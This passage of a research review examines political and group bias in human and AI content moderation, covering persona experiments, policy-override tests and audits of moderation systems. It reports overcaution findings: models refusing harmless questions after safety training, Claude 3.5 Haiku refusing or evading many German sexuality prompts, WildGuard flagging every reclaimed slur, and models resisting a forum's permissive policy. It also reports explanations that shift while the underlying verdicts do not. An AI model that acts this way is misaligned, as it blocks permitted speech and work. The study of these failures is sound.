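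The crowd workers were also giving opinions, in Röttger's sense, and did not follow any platform's policy. A detailed rule might narrow the gaps, but someone would still have to choose it. The measure of protection rises when a pool removes comments that a group dislikes, but it does not account for silencing the people who wrote them, so a pool that removes far too much can look very protective. Chen and Lee do not present the results as estimates of what happens on any real platform. They recommend that developers choose explicitly whose judgements a model learns, for instance through a method called jury learning.

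### Disagreement inside a community

Talk of Black or LGB moderators can suggest that the members of each group share a view. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this idea on reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group now use with affection or pride. They recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities and collected their judgments on 300 posts, 100 each containing the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) or the b-word. Annotators judged only posts containing a slur that targets a community they belong to. For each post, they said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it addressed and whether a moderation model should report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the community and then supposing that the author did not.

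Agreement among annotators, measured by alpha, averaged 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, well below the 0.80 or so that researchers usually want. When annotators were asked whether a slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither, they all gave the same answer for only 3 to 7 percent of posts, and that answer was almost always "neither".

Some of this disagreement came from ambiguity. One tweet mocked people who wanted "a lemonade moment". One annotator read the phrase as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense, and they gave the tweet opposite labels. A few posts used the f-word to mean a cigarette, as in British English. The annotators saw only the text of each post, but a platform could often supply the author's profile and the rest of the conversation. Interviews with seven of the annotators also uncovered differences that more context would not remove.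 One trans person did not reclaim the f-word because they thought gay men had reclaimed it for themselves. Both people interviewed about the b-word had grown up hearing it mainly as an attack on women and encountered reclaimed uses only later.

Chance and colleagues recruited a small sample through networks of people who work in AI, so the study cannot show how common each attitude is in any community. It is still evidence against a popular remedy, recruiting annotators who know how a community speaks. These annotators can correct an outsider's mistakes, but they may not agree on the right label, so even a moderation pool with many Black members would have to settle disputes among them.

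### The same post in ten countries

Both within and between countries, people agree more about extreme cases than about everything else. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people in every country considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful but disagreed strongly about sexually explicit language.

*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 13,475 people in ten countries, found that people can disagree about how to handle even an extreme post. Participants saw a post saying that certain people "should be punished" and calling them "filthy animals". The researchers adapted the wording from an example of a violation in Twitter's guidelines, and randomly varied whether the post attacked someone over ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

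Overall, 72 percent wanted the platform to delete the post or suspend its author, and 7 percent wanted it to do nothing. Support for deletion or suspension ranged from 56 percent in the United States to 82 percent in France. When the post attacked someone over gender, support was 48 percent in the United States and 84 percent in South Africa. About half of Americans would therefore have disagreed with a moderator who took either action against that post, even though it closely resembled the platform's own example of a violation.

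In most of the countries, people on the political right were less likely to want deletion or suspension. The gap between the two ends of the spectrum was 14 percentage points in France and 24 in Britain, but there was no clear gap in Slovakia or South Africa. In all ten countries, people who cared more about preventing harm than about free speech were 11 to 30 points more likely to want deletion or suspension. The post was worded so bluntly that ambiguity explains little of the disagreement over what to do about it.

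### Partisans agree on the order but not on the threshold

American surveys appear to conflict on whether Democrats and Republicans agree about what is harmful. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,357 people in December 2023, giving them descriptions of hateful posts and asking which they would remove if they ran the platform. The descriptions randomly varied the group attacked, the severity of the language, and the party and social position of the post's author.

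Democrats and Republicans were both more willing to remove attacks on Black people and Jews than attacks on white people, and both were more willing to remove posts with more severe language. Neither group was more willing to remove posts because they came from the other party's supporters. The parties differed most clearly on Palestinians, as only Democrats were more willing to remove attacks on them than attacks on white people. Democrats also underestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on Black people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on Jews or white people.

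Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, found that Democrats and Republicans were deeply divided over whether false news headlines should be removed. They showed false headlines to 1,120 Democrats and Republicans and told them that fact-checkers had established the headlines were false. Democrats wanted to remove a headline 69 percent of the time and Republicans 34 percent. Even among participants who accepted that the headlines were false, Democrats were nearly twice as likely to want them removed. Republicans were equally lenient towards headlines that helped either party. Democrats were a little more lenient towards headlines that helped their own party, wanting to remove 64 percent of them compared with 75 percent of the others.

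One survey covers hate speech and the other misinformation, but their results are consistent. Solomon and colleagues also found that Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to remove a post, and nearly 25 points more likely when it used dehumanising language. The parties largely agree about which hateful posts are worse but disagree about how bad a post must be to justify removal. They could accept similar scores from a classifier but would set different thresholds. A forum could probably rank hateful posts in a way that satisfies both parties, but one party would find any threshold too strict or the other would find it too lax.

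This agreement may be weaker for real posts. Solomon and colleagues told participants the target and severity of the language, so they did not have to decide for themselves whether a post was dehumanising. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025), Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues instead showed 2,622 Americans and Germans realistic mock posts. Severity again had the largest effect, but the Americans judged attacks on their own political camp more harshly and attacks from it more leniently. The German results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant.

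In a series of studies reported in *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false*, Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray found that people are willing to censor material that seems harmful and untrue, and that such material often comes from their political opponents. A moderator who believes they are applying one standard to everybody could therefore still delete more of the other side's posts.

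### Human reviewers as the alternative

Human judgements of harmful content also vary for reasons unrelated to the post, which matters because critics of automated moderation often want people to make the decisions instead. In a study by Munzert and colleagues, participants each judged eight posts. They rated the later ones as less hateful than the first, as though they were getting used to hate, but became more inclined to delete them. Reading a short introduction about either free speech or new regulation also made posts seem slightly less hateful. Even for "Women should be punched in the face", one of the six most hateful posts in the study, no more than 52 percent of participants wanted deletion. Munzert and colleagues doubt that such judgements can serve as a gold standard for automated systems.

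Software may well be more consistent than people. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators giving their own opinions disagreed on about 26 percent of posts on average, and those with detailed guidelines disagreed on about 6 percent. Gomez and colleagues found that two retrained versions of one toxicity classifier classified about 8 percent of posts differently. The two studies used different posts, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The two versions were also trained on the same labels, so their matching results could reflect a shared prejudice.

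People can do things that a conventional classifier can't, such as asking an author what a post meant or noticing that a rule makes no sense in a new case, but these abilities don't make them neutral. If the forum switched off its software and had Ruth, Owen and Mina moderate on separate shifts using the same two-part rule, Ruth would remove the landlord post, while Owen and Mina would leave it up.

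## Experiments that change a model's political outlook or instructions

Ruth, Owen and Mina differ in politics, upbringing and much else, so it is unclear which difference caused them to disagree. Models are easier to study because researchers can change one thing about a model, such as the news it learned from or the instructions it receives, and have it judge the same posts again. If the verdicts shift by more than random variation would explain, the change caused the shift.

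### Left-wing and right-wing reading

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). It used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that engineers often turn into classifiers. The researchers continued RoBERTa's pretraining on each of four collections of text: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit communities. They first filtered out posts that looked hateful, because they wanted to test the effect of respectable partisan text. They then trained each version to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples and settings.

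The researchers used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, to check whether the training had changed the model's outlook. The test scores respondents from −10 to 10 on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small.

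Overall performance barely changed. F1 on the main hate speech dataset was 81.8 after extra training on left-leaning Reddit posts, 80.2 after training on right-leaning ones and 81.2 with no extra training. But both left-leaning versions were better than both right-leaning ones at detecting hate against Black people, Muslims and LGBTQ people, while both right-leaning versions were better at detecting hate against white people. For example, the right-leaning versions flagged a joke about priests abusing children, which the dataset labels as hate against Christians, and the left-leaning versions missed it. The reverse happened with a post complaining about "race mixing".

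These differences are small, mostly one or two points, and the paper gives no margins of error for individual groups. Politics was also not the only influence, since the widest gap for any group, 3.2 points on hate against men, was between the two right-leaning versions, one trained on news and the other on Reddit. Still, the experiment supports a causal explanation for the correlation that Ceron and colleagues found between the politics of training data and of models. Training text with the obvious hate removed can affect which groups a classifier protects best, even when every classifier is then trained on the same labels.

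Feng and colleagues also combined model versions with different political leanings, which raised F1 to 83.6. But they compared the combination only with single models, and combining models often helps regardless of their leanings.

### Moderating in character

Few forums will retrain a model on partisan news, but anyone can instruct a model to act as a particular sort of moderator. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions using personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. The researchers had six open models take the Political Compass Test in character, using a collection of 200,000 computer-written personas. For each model, they then selected 400 personas with extreme results, 100 from each corner of the compass.

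Three of the models read only text: Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with 70 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each of the 400 roles, they judged the same 10,000 statements, some hateful towards groups such as women, Muslims or white people. The other three models can also process images and judged 458 memes.

Giving the models a persona hardly changed their accuracy. The largest Llama model classified 78.0 percent of the statements correctly without a persona and 78.3 percent on average with one. The main exception was a small image model, whose accuracy fell from 64 to 57 percent.

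Recall, the share of hateful statements that a model flags, varied much more than accuracy. In the large Llama model, it was 73.8 percent for personas from the authoritarian right and 83.5 percent for those from the libertarian left. The published rates imply that the libertarian-left personas flagged about 520 more statements per 10,000, of which roughly 210 were hateful and 310 acceptable. These correct and mistaken flags mostly cancelled out, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point.

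Recall also differed among left-wing personas. Libertarian-left personas had the highest recall in five of the six models, but authoritarian-left personas had the lowest recall in Qwen2.5-32B.

Civelli and colleagues also measured how much the personas agreed on the 10,000 statements. With the large Llama model, the average kappa was 0.88 between personas from the same corner of the compass and 0.84 between personas from different corners. With the small Llama model, there was almost no difference (0.84 and 0.83).

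Agreement was much lower on a third dataset, 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. For these posts the researchers used a second set of 400 personas per model, half from the far left and half from the far right on economic issues. In the large Llama model, kappa was 0.58 for two personas on the same side and 0.41 for two on opposite sides. Even personas on the same side disagreed a good deal, so something besides left and right was affecting the verdicts. The persona descriptions do vary in many other ways. For example, one libertarian-left persona in the paper is a sports fan who does not follow college basketball.

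All 688 posts carry a hateful label, so a classifier that matched the labels perfectly would flag every one. To compare the two sides, the researchers used an odds ratio. If left-wing personas flag a share *p*L of the posts and right-wing personas a share *p*R,

odds ratio = [*p*L / (1 − *p*L)] / [*p*R / (1 − *p*R)].

A ratio above 1 means that the left-wing personas were more likely than the right-wing ones to flag a post, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse. The table gives results for the two Llama models.

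| Group attacked | Small model: left / right personas | Odds ratio | Large model: left / right personas | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% / 48% | 2.14 | 70% / 51% | 2.19 |
| Communists | 65% / 43% | 2.47 | 69% / 55% | 1.78 |
| Conservatives | 56% / 42% | 1.77 | 54% / 62% | 0.73 |
| Republicans | 51% / 41% | 1.54 | 56% / 68% | 0.59 |

In the small model, left-wing personas flagged more attacks, whoever the target was. In the large one, personas on each side were more likely to flag attacks on their own side, and Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern more weakly. Munzert and colleagues found a similar pattern among the Americans they surveyed, so the larger models may have just imitated partisans more accurately. We can't tell from this test which personas were better judges, because it included no acceptable posts that they could have flagged by mistake.

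### From a role to the model's own verdicts

The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), a press statement about this research, warns that language models risk leaning towards certain perspectives when they identify hateful comments. The experiment supports the narrower claim that models can adopt different perspectives when instructed to. Its prompts told the models to reflect each persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content", and the models did so. This provides little evidence of how the models lean when they are not assigned a persona.

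The researchers also chose personas from the extremes, which makes any difference easier to detect and larger than a typical user would cause. For models without a persona, the paper reports only accuracy and F1, the two measures that did not show the differences between personas. A forum that used the large Llama model without a persona could not tell from these results whether the model's verdicts were closer to those of the left-wing or the right-wing personas.

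Models with quite different politics can have the same 78 percent accuracy, so if a supplier reports only that figure, the forum's managers should ask for recall and false positives by target. They should also be careful with their own instructions. A prompt that begins "You moderate a forum for renters" might act as a mild persona, though this study did not test one.

Other experiments suggest that personas have limited influence on how models judge ordinary hate speech. The same group's earlier study, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found that a persona's ideology had a fairly minor effect on one image model's verdicts, even when the prompt emphasised the persona's politics. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and found that political personas affected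 hate speech detection less than model size or the group under attack did. For most posts, then, the forum's choice of model probably matters more than a political role in the prompt, though posts about politics may be an exception.

Debevc and colleagues also found problems with the Political Compass Test. They worked out its scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website. Only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score, so each of those answers has a large effect on it. More importantly for claims of neutrality, a model that guesses at random, or always picks the first option while the researchers rotate the order, lands in the exact centre on average. A developer who advertises a centrist score may therefore have a moderate model or one whose answers barely depend on the questions.

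According to the University of Queensland statement, the researchers want neutral arbiters to oversee high-stakes moderation. The statement does not name any, and human overseers have their own biases. A panel from rival camps would be easier to arrange than a neutral one. It could compare how often the software flags equally severe attacks on each camp, but its members would first have to agree on which attacks are equally severe.

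### Overruling a model's own standard

A forum is more likely to give a model a policy than a political persona, and rewording the policy can change the model's verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Paschalides and colleagues in which adding a definition of hate speech altered up to 28 percent of the predictions of small, fast models but did not consistently improve accuracy. More detailed rules did reduce over-flagging in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). The forum needs to know how often a model will apply the policy when it conflicts with the model's default standard.

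Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, proposed a way to measure this. The three researchers, who work at eBay, first told a model that it was a content moderator and asked it to answer "remove" or "allow", without giving any criteria. They then repeated the task under a permissive policy and a strict one. For the permissive policy they examined only the items that the model had originally removed, and for the strict policy only those it had originally allowed. The override success rate is

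OSR = items whose verdict changed / items examined,

and the remainder, 1 − OSR, is what they call alignment inertia. If a model with no policy removed 200 posts, and a permissive policy led it to leave up 150 of them, its override success rate would be 75 percent and its inertia 25 percent.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 500 health claims and 500 posts from a hate speech collection, with these override success rates:

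| Policy | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, permissive | 50.9% | 73.4% |
| Hate speech, strict | 48.0% | 58.1% |
| Health claims, permissive | 69.4% | 80.0% |
| Health claims, strict | 10.2% | 67.4% |

The lowest figure is striking. The strict health policy told Llama to remove every claim without clear mainstream medical support, and to remove a claim if in doubt, yet Llama changed only 10.2 percent of the verdicts examined. But the measure counts any change of verdict as a success, whether or not the policy called for it. The strict policy allows true claims, and most of the claims that Llama had left up were true. A breakdown by type of claim gives a fairer picture:

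| Claims the model had first allowed | What the strict policy requires | Llama then removed | Mistral then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Remove | 17.2% | 82.9% |
| Partly true | Remove | 16.1% | 63.6% |
| True | Allow | 6.1% | 63.2% |

Llama's failure to follow the instruction remains serious, since it kept more than four in five of these false claims. Mistral removed far more of them, but the last row shows that it also removed nearly two thirds of the true claims, so it had become stricter about almost everything. A high override success rate can therefore mean either that a model follows a policy or that it overreacts to one.

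The permissive health policy produced the opposite mistake. Although it still banned claims that contradict the scientific consensus, Llama released 61 percent of the false claims it had originally removed, and Mistral released 64 percent. These releases all count towards the models' success rates.

The hate speech results need the same correction. Llama had originally allowed 127 posts, but 99 of them were labeled neither hateful nor offensive, so nothing in the strict policy justified removing them. The published percentages imply that Llama removed 24 of the other 28 posts (86 percent) and 37 of the 99 harmless ones. The headline rate of 48 percent counts both the correct and the mistaken removals.

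Barreto and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples labelled under each policy, training only a small set of added weights. Under the strict hate speech policy, the fine-tuned Llama removed only 5 of the 99 harmless posts and still caught 22 of the other 28, so it was following the policy more closely than before. Its override success rate nevertheless dropped to 21.3 percent, which they describe as a paradoxical worsening. Llama's rate for the strict health policy rose from 10.2 to 45.2 percent, which suggests that examples can shift some verdicts that a written instruction cannot, although this figure also mixes true claims with false ones.

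The models usually assigned a high probability to the verdicts that did not change after fine-tuning. The average was between 61 and 95 percent in seven of the eight combinations of model and policy, and 41 percent in the other. The researchers also used TRAK, a method for estimating how much each training example influences a verdict, to test whether fine-tuning had less influence on the unchanged verdicts. In six of the eight cases, TRAK's estimates separated changed from unchanged verdicts well, with an AUC of at least 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed verdict gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unchanged one.) In one case the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

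Both models are small and well behind the best systems of 2026. The researchers chose open models because a company that sells access to a closed one may add hidden instructions, and nobody could then tell whether resistance to the policy came from the training or from those instructions. Models built specifically to follow a policy prompt may be easier to overrule. The appendix gives a single starting prompt for both subjects, and it describes every item as a "health claim". If the researchers also used that wording for the hate speech posts, it could have distorted the verdicts they took as the model's own standard.

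A forum could adapt the test with little effort. Its managers would select posts on which the model's default verdict conflicts with their policy, add the policy to the prompt, and count how many verdicts change as the policy requires. They would also need posts on which the model already agrees with the policy, to check whether adding it makes any of those verdicts wrong. "Landlords are parasites" would be a useful test post if the policy expressly allowed harsh words about occupations.

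### The effect of safety training

The results for Llama and Mistral do not show which stage of training made their standards so hard to change. The clearest evidence on this question concerns refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that models with full later training refused 23.9 percent of culturally sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of harmless ones. In two open families, OLMo-3 and Tulu-3, the gap between the two rates grew with each later stage of training. Because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, this comparison is close to an experiment on the training itself. Model size did not predict the gap. Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Wrong Kind of Right*, likewise found that models can react so strongly to superficial signs of a safety issue that they override objective evidence, and that this behavior emerges after instruction training.

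The evidence on moderation verdicts is weaker. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared models with heavy safety training to "uncensored" models with very little. The uncensored models were less accurate at detecting hate speech (64.1 percent against 69.0), and political personas influenced them more easily. The two sets of models may also differ in other ways, and Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution against attributing the results to safety training alone.

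If safety training does make a model resist political personas, it might also make the model resist a forum's legitimate policy. A model cannot reliably distinguish a manager who wants to permit rude language from a partisan who wants to permit abuse of opponents. Some small models resist even a simple request to be more tolerant. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), one Gemma model rated political tweets as more likely offensive than not in 2,621 of 3,564 judgements, and the tendency persisted when the prompt gave it a persona that downplays offence.

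Safety training may also make models reluctant to say that a post takes a side. Rogers and Zhang had earlier used GPT-3.5 to label posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. When human experts corrected those labels, they mostly changed "neutral" to "pro-Russian". In *A bias towards neutrality?* (2025), Rogers and Zhang gave the posts to four open models that differed in how strongly they avoided stereotypes, and found that the more guarded models chose "neutral" more often. These are older models that differ in many respects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training. The models also largely agreed with one another against the experts, which Rogers and Zhang acknowledge some readers might take as a reason to doubt the experts. But some of the posts are hard to see as neutral, such as a story about a man who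 left his wife and children for a Ukrainian refugee.

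## Audits that give many systems the same content

A forum choosing moderation software can send the same posts to several suppliers and compare the verdicts. Researchers who do this on a larger scale call it an audit. Some audits run the same content through different systems to measure how much the choice of system matters. Others test whether a single system is group-blind by changing only the group that a post names.

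### Seven systems and 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million English sentences from templates and ran them through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general language models.

Each hostile sentence begins with "all" or "some", names a group and adds one of 55 hostile phrases. It then either ends or continues with one of 70 incitements, which range from mild suggestions of exclusion to instructions for a specific harmful act. Because the researchers used every combination, each group appears in the same 7,668 sentences. That total implies 54 phrases rather than 55 (2 × 54 × 71 = 7,668), so one may be missing. The 125 groups include races, religions and sexual orientations, but also occupations, education levels and political camps. Some appear under slurs as well as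 neutral names. About 379,000 other sentences were neutral or complimentary.

Average scores for the hostile sentences ran from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems also differed about particular groups:

| System | Attacks on "woke people" | Attacks on Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | not given |
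| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

For "woke people", the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.526, although every system scored the same sentences. Scores were most consistent for attacks based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and least consistent for those based on education, class or interests. In *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, an Annenberg School for Communication article about the study, Lelkes describes technology companies as de facto arbiters of public speech that lack "any consistent standard".

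The study supports that complaint, but the gap of 0.526 doesn't measure how often the systems would reach different verdicts, because their scores are not on the same scale. Perspective API estimates toxicity, the two moderation services report confidence that a sentence breaks a rule, and the language models give a number because they are prompted to. Fasching and Lelkes worked out from the results that Mistral's service flags sentences that score above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. A sentence that scored 0.5 on both would therefore count as hate speech for OpenAI's service but not for Mistral's, even though Mistral's gives higher scores on average.

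Part of the 0.526 gap on "woke people" also reflects the lower average score of OpenAI's service across all the groups. That average was between 0.58 and 0.71, which is 0.23 to 0.36 below Mistral's and accounts for 44 to 68 percent of the gap.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see what each model would count as hate on its own. Their results therefore apply much better to a forum manager who just asks a model whether a post is hateful than to one who supplies a policy. Without a definition, the audit also has no correct answers to compare the models' scores with. The researchers define hate speech as disparagement based on protected characteristics such as race or sexual orientation. By that definition, a low score for an insult to anti-vaxxers, one of the 125 groups in the study, may well be right.

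The sentences are also built from templates, which Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge cannot reproduce the irony, coded language and replies to other people found in real posts. The four language models date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

### When swapping the group is a fair test

Because the systems use different scales, the table's two columns should be compared within each row. All six systems with both figures scored attacks on Christians higher than the same attacks on "woke people", by only 0.03 for Mistral's service but by 0.40 for OpenAI's.

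Whether that is a fault depends on the policy. OpenAI's "hate" category covers religion but does not mention political outlook, so a system that applied it faithfully should score the two attacks differently. It is reasonable to demand equal treatment only for groups that the policy treats alike. The forum could reasonably expect the same verdict on "Catholics are parasites" and "Methodists are parasites". If its policy protects religion but not occupation, it should expect a different verdict on "landlords are parasites".

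The sentence must also mean the same thing about both groups. "Neo-Nazis are not welcome in this café" excludes people for what they believe and do, while the same sentence about Jews is bigotry. HateCheck, a widely used set of test posts, marks the sentences in which one group can be swapped for another. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), 421 of HateCheck's 553 templates that name a group have the same wording and the same correct label for all seven groups it covers. The other 132 apply only to some groups. Of these, 81 test reclaimed slurs and 30 test words that look like slurs but mean something else, and these words often have no equivalent for other groups.

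*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes two ways to replace the group mentioned in a post. In the first, a language model finds the group and replaces it with any other group of the same kind. In the second, the model has to choose the replacement from a list that the researchers wrote. The list gives researchers more control, since a model that picks freely may pick some groups more often than others or choose comparisons that make no sense.

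Researchers can also keep a remark the same and change who is said to have made it. *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) asked four open models to rate how polite or offensive various remarks were. The models were far more likely to rate a remark "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person. This is stronger evidence of bias than different results for Christians and "woke people", because few policies treat an ordinary remark as worse when a Black person makes it. It also complicates the advice to give a model more context, since the author's identity can help a model recognise a reclaimed slur but can also bias its judgement against the author.

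### Real sentences without a swap

Swapping also places each group in equally hostile content, so differences in base rates cannot explain differences in flagging. Audits of naturally occurring text lack that control. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guard models and four filters used to clean training data on sentences from a large public crawl of the web.

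All three guard models flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people. The rates were 38 percent versus 22 percent for Llama Guard 3, and 68 percent versus 44 percent for Qwen3Guard. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the systems erase marginalised groups.

The figures are worrying, but the sentences about each group were different, so the guard models may have flagged them for other content, as the most extreme result suggests. Llama Guard flagged 96 percent of sentences mentioning Central Americans, against 26 percent for other regions. One of the four filters, a simple list of sexual words, caught 99 percent of the same Central American sentences, so nearly all of them contained a sexual term. Many may have come from pornography or escort adverts. That would reflect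 how the web depicts Central American people, and a moderation system could flag those pages without being biased against the group. Deleting them would still remove much of what the sample contained about Central Americans, which is a failure of neutrality of effect.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91 percent of those that the guard models flagged. This figure is a limited measure of the models' errors because the researchers had picked extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, and because the students weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, without applying any service's policy. For example, all three guard models classified an advert for "call girls in Hyderabad" as unsafe, but the students favoured keeping it because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. A forum that bans adverts for paid sex would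 remove it.

### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang chose content for which context matters even more. They used 300 posts with reclaimed or derogatory slurs, which members of the targeted communities had labelled. They ran the posts through four general language models and four moderation systems, with Perspective API for comparison. The main task was to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

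Agreement with the majority label was poor, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across all the posts. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance, and the best, Llama 3, reached a kappa of only 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on about 59 percent of the posts. Only two systems beat that, and only after receiving extra definitions. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

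As a group, systems built for moderation did no better than general models. Chance and Chang conclude that what happens to a post containing reclaimed language depends less on any stated policy than on which supplier the platform uses.

Several features of the test may make the systems look worse than they are. The community annotators often disagreed with one another, especially about the n-word, so a different panel might have produced different majority labels. The systems were also designed for different tasks. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" as "derogatory", but a mildly derogatory use of the b-word might not break any rule. WildGuard was designed mainly for requests to chatbots. The annotators labelled each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt for the language models did not mention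 this, so a model given that prompt was not necessarily wrong to treat the n-word as an insult.

WildGuard's result is still a problem for a platform that wants to use it on social media. If it flags every reclaimed use of a slur, Black and gay users will lose posts, regardless of how the disputed cases should be labeled.

### Definitions and the reasons models give

Chance and Chang then tried to correct the language models with a second prompt. It defined a reclaimed slur as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity", defined derogatory use, and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 moved closer to the human labels, while Llama 3 and WildChat, a small model trained on chatbot conversations, moved further away. The improvements may have come from the information about the author as much as from the definitions, since the prompt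 added both.

The study corrected ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, differently, by adding a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts too, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word, the falls were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, and a higher threshold for flagging posts might have had much the same effect. Barreto and colleagues' small models had shown similar shifts in overall strictness.

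The written explanations changed more obviously. Without definitions, the models explained their verdicts on the b-word by citing playful or affectionate language, and on the f-word by citing LGBTQ identity and relationships. With definitions, the explanations for all three slurs converged on words from the prompt, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the second prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why an n-word post was *derogatory*. Chance and Chang infer that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it.

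The word counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A model that correctly applied the definition might well write that a post "is not reclamatory", and the counts leave out the "not". Chance and Chang point out the same problem with "positive", which ranks high in explanations of derogatory verdicts because the models repeatedly wrote that positive intent was absent. Using the definition's words also doesn't prove that the definition made no difference, since judges tend to use the words of the law they apply.

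The results for Llama 3 and WildChat are more persuasive, since the new vocabulary appeared in their explanations while their verdicts became less accurate. Explanations from different models were also worded very similarly even when the verdicts conflicted. So if the forum adds a definition of "hateful" to its prompt and the model starts quoting it, the managers have learned little about whether the right posts are coming down and would still have to check the verdicts.

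Chance and Chang could not steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard in this way because both models have a fixed output format. They argue that the systems whose criteria are hardest to inspect are also the hardest to correct. That is plausible for WildGuard, which returns three yes-or-no answers without naming the harm it found, but less clear for Llama Guard, whose original version accepted a different list of harms in the prompt.

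### Refusals in thirteen languages

In another large audit, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 1,118 sensitive questions and statements to 15 language models, in 13 languages and through connections from 12 countries. They measured how often the models refused to answer or answered evasively, and presented the results in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* at a security conference in February 2026. The audit often comes up in this debate, although it does not test how models judge posts.

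Claude 3.5 Haiku refused or evaded 54 percent of the prompts about sexuality in the German set, while GPT-4.1 did so for 7 percent. Evasive replies were most common in Zulu, at 25 percent. However, the study counted a broad range of replies as evasive. These included openly disagreeing with a user who wrote that gay people are a burden on society, although many people would call that a direct answer.

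The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Russia had the highest rate, 33 percent compared with an average of 30, but OpenAI's and Google's online models were not available there. The Russian figure for online models is therefore based on three systems, one of which was Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most restrictive in the study.

### Different values, different thresholds or mistakes

Two systems can disagree about a post because one is stricter, because they have different ideas of harm, or because one has made a mistake. Consider two invented systems, one that acts on scores above 0.63 and another that acts above 0.40:

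| Post | System A (acts above 0.63) | System B (acts above 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| A threat with a home address | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| "Landlords are parasites" | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Swearing at a landlord | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A polite complaint about rent | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A removes the swearing and B leaves it up, but they rank the four posts in the same order, and lowering B's threshold to 0.25 would end the disagreement. Their scores for "Landlords are parasites" differ by 0.40, yet both remove it. An auditor can test for differences in strictness by adjusting each system's threshold until all of them flag the same share of posts, then counting the remaining disagreements.

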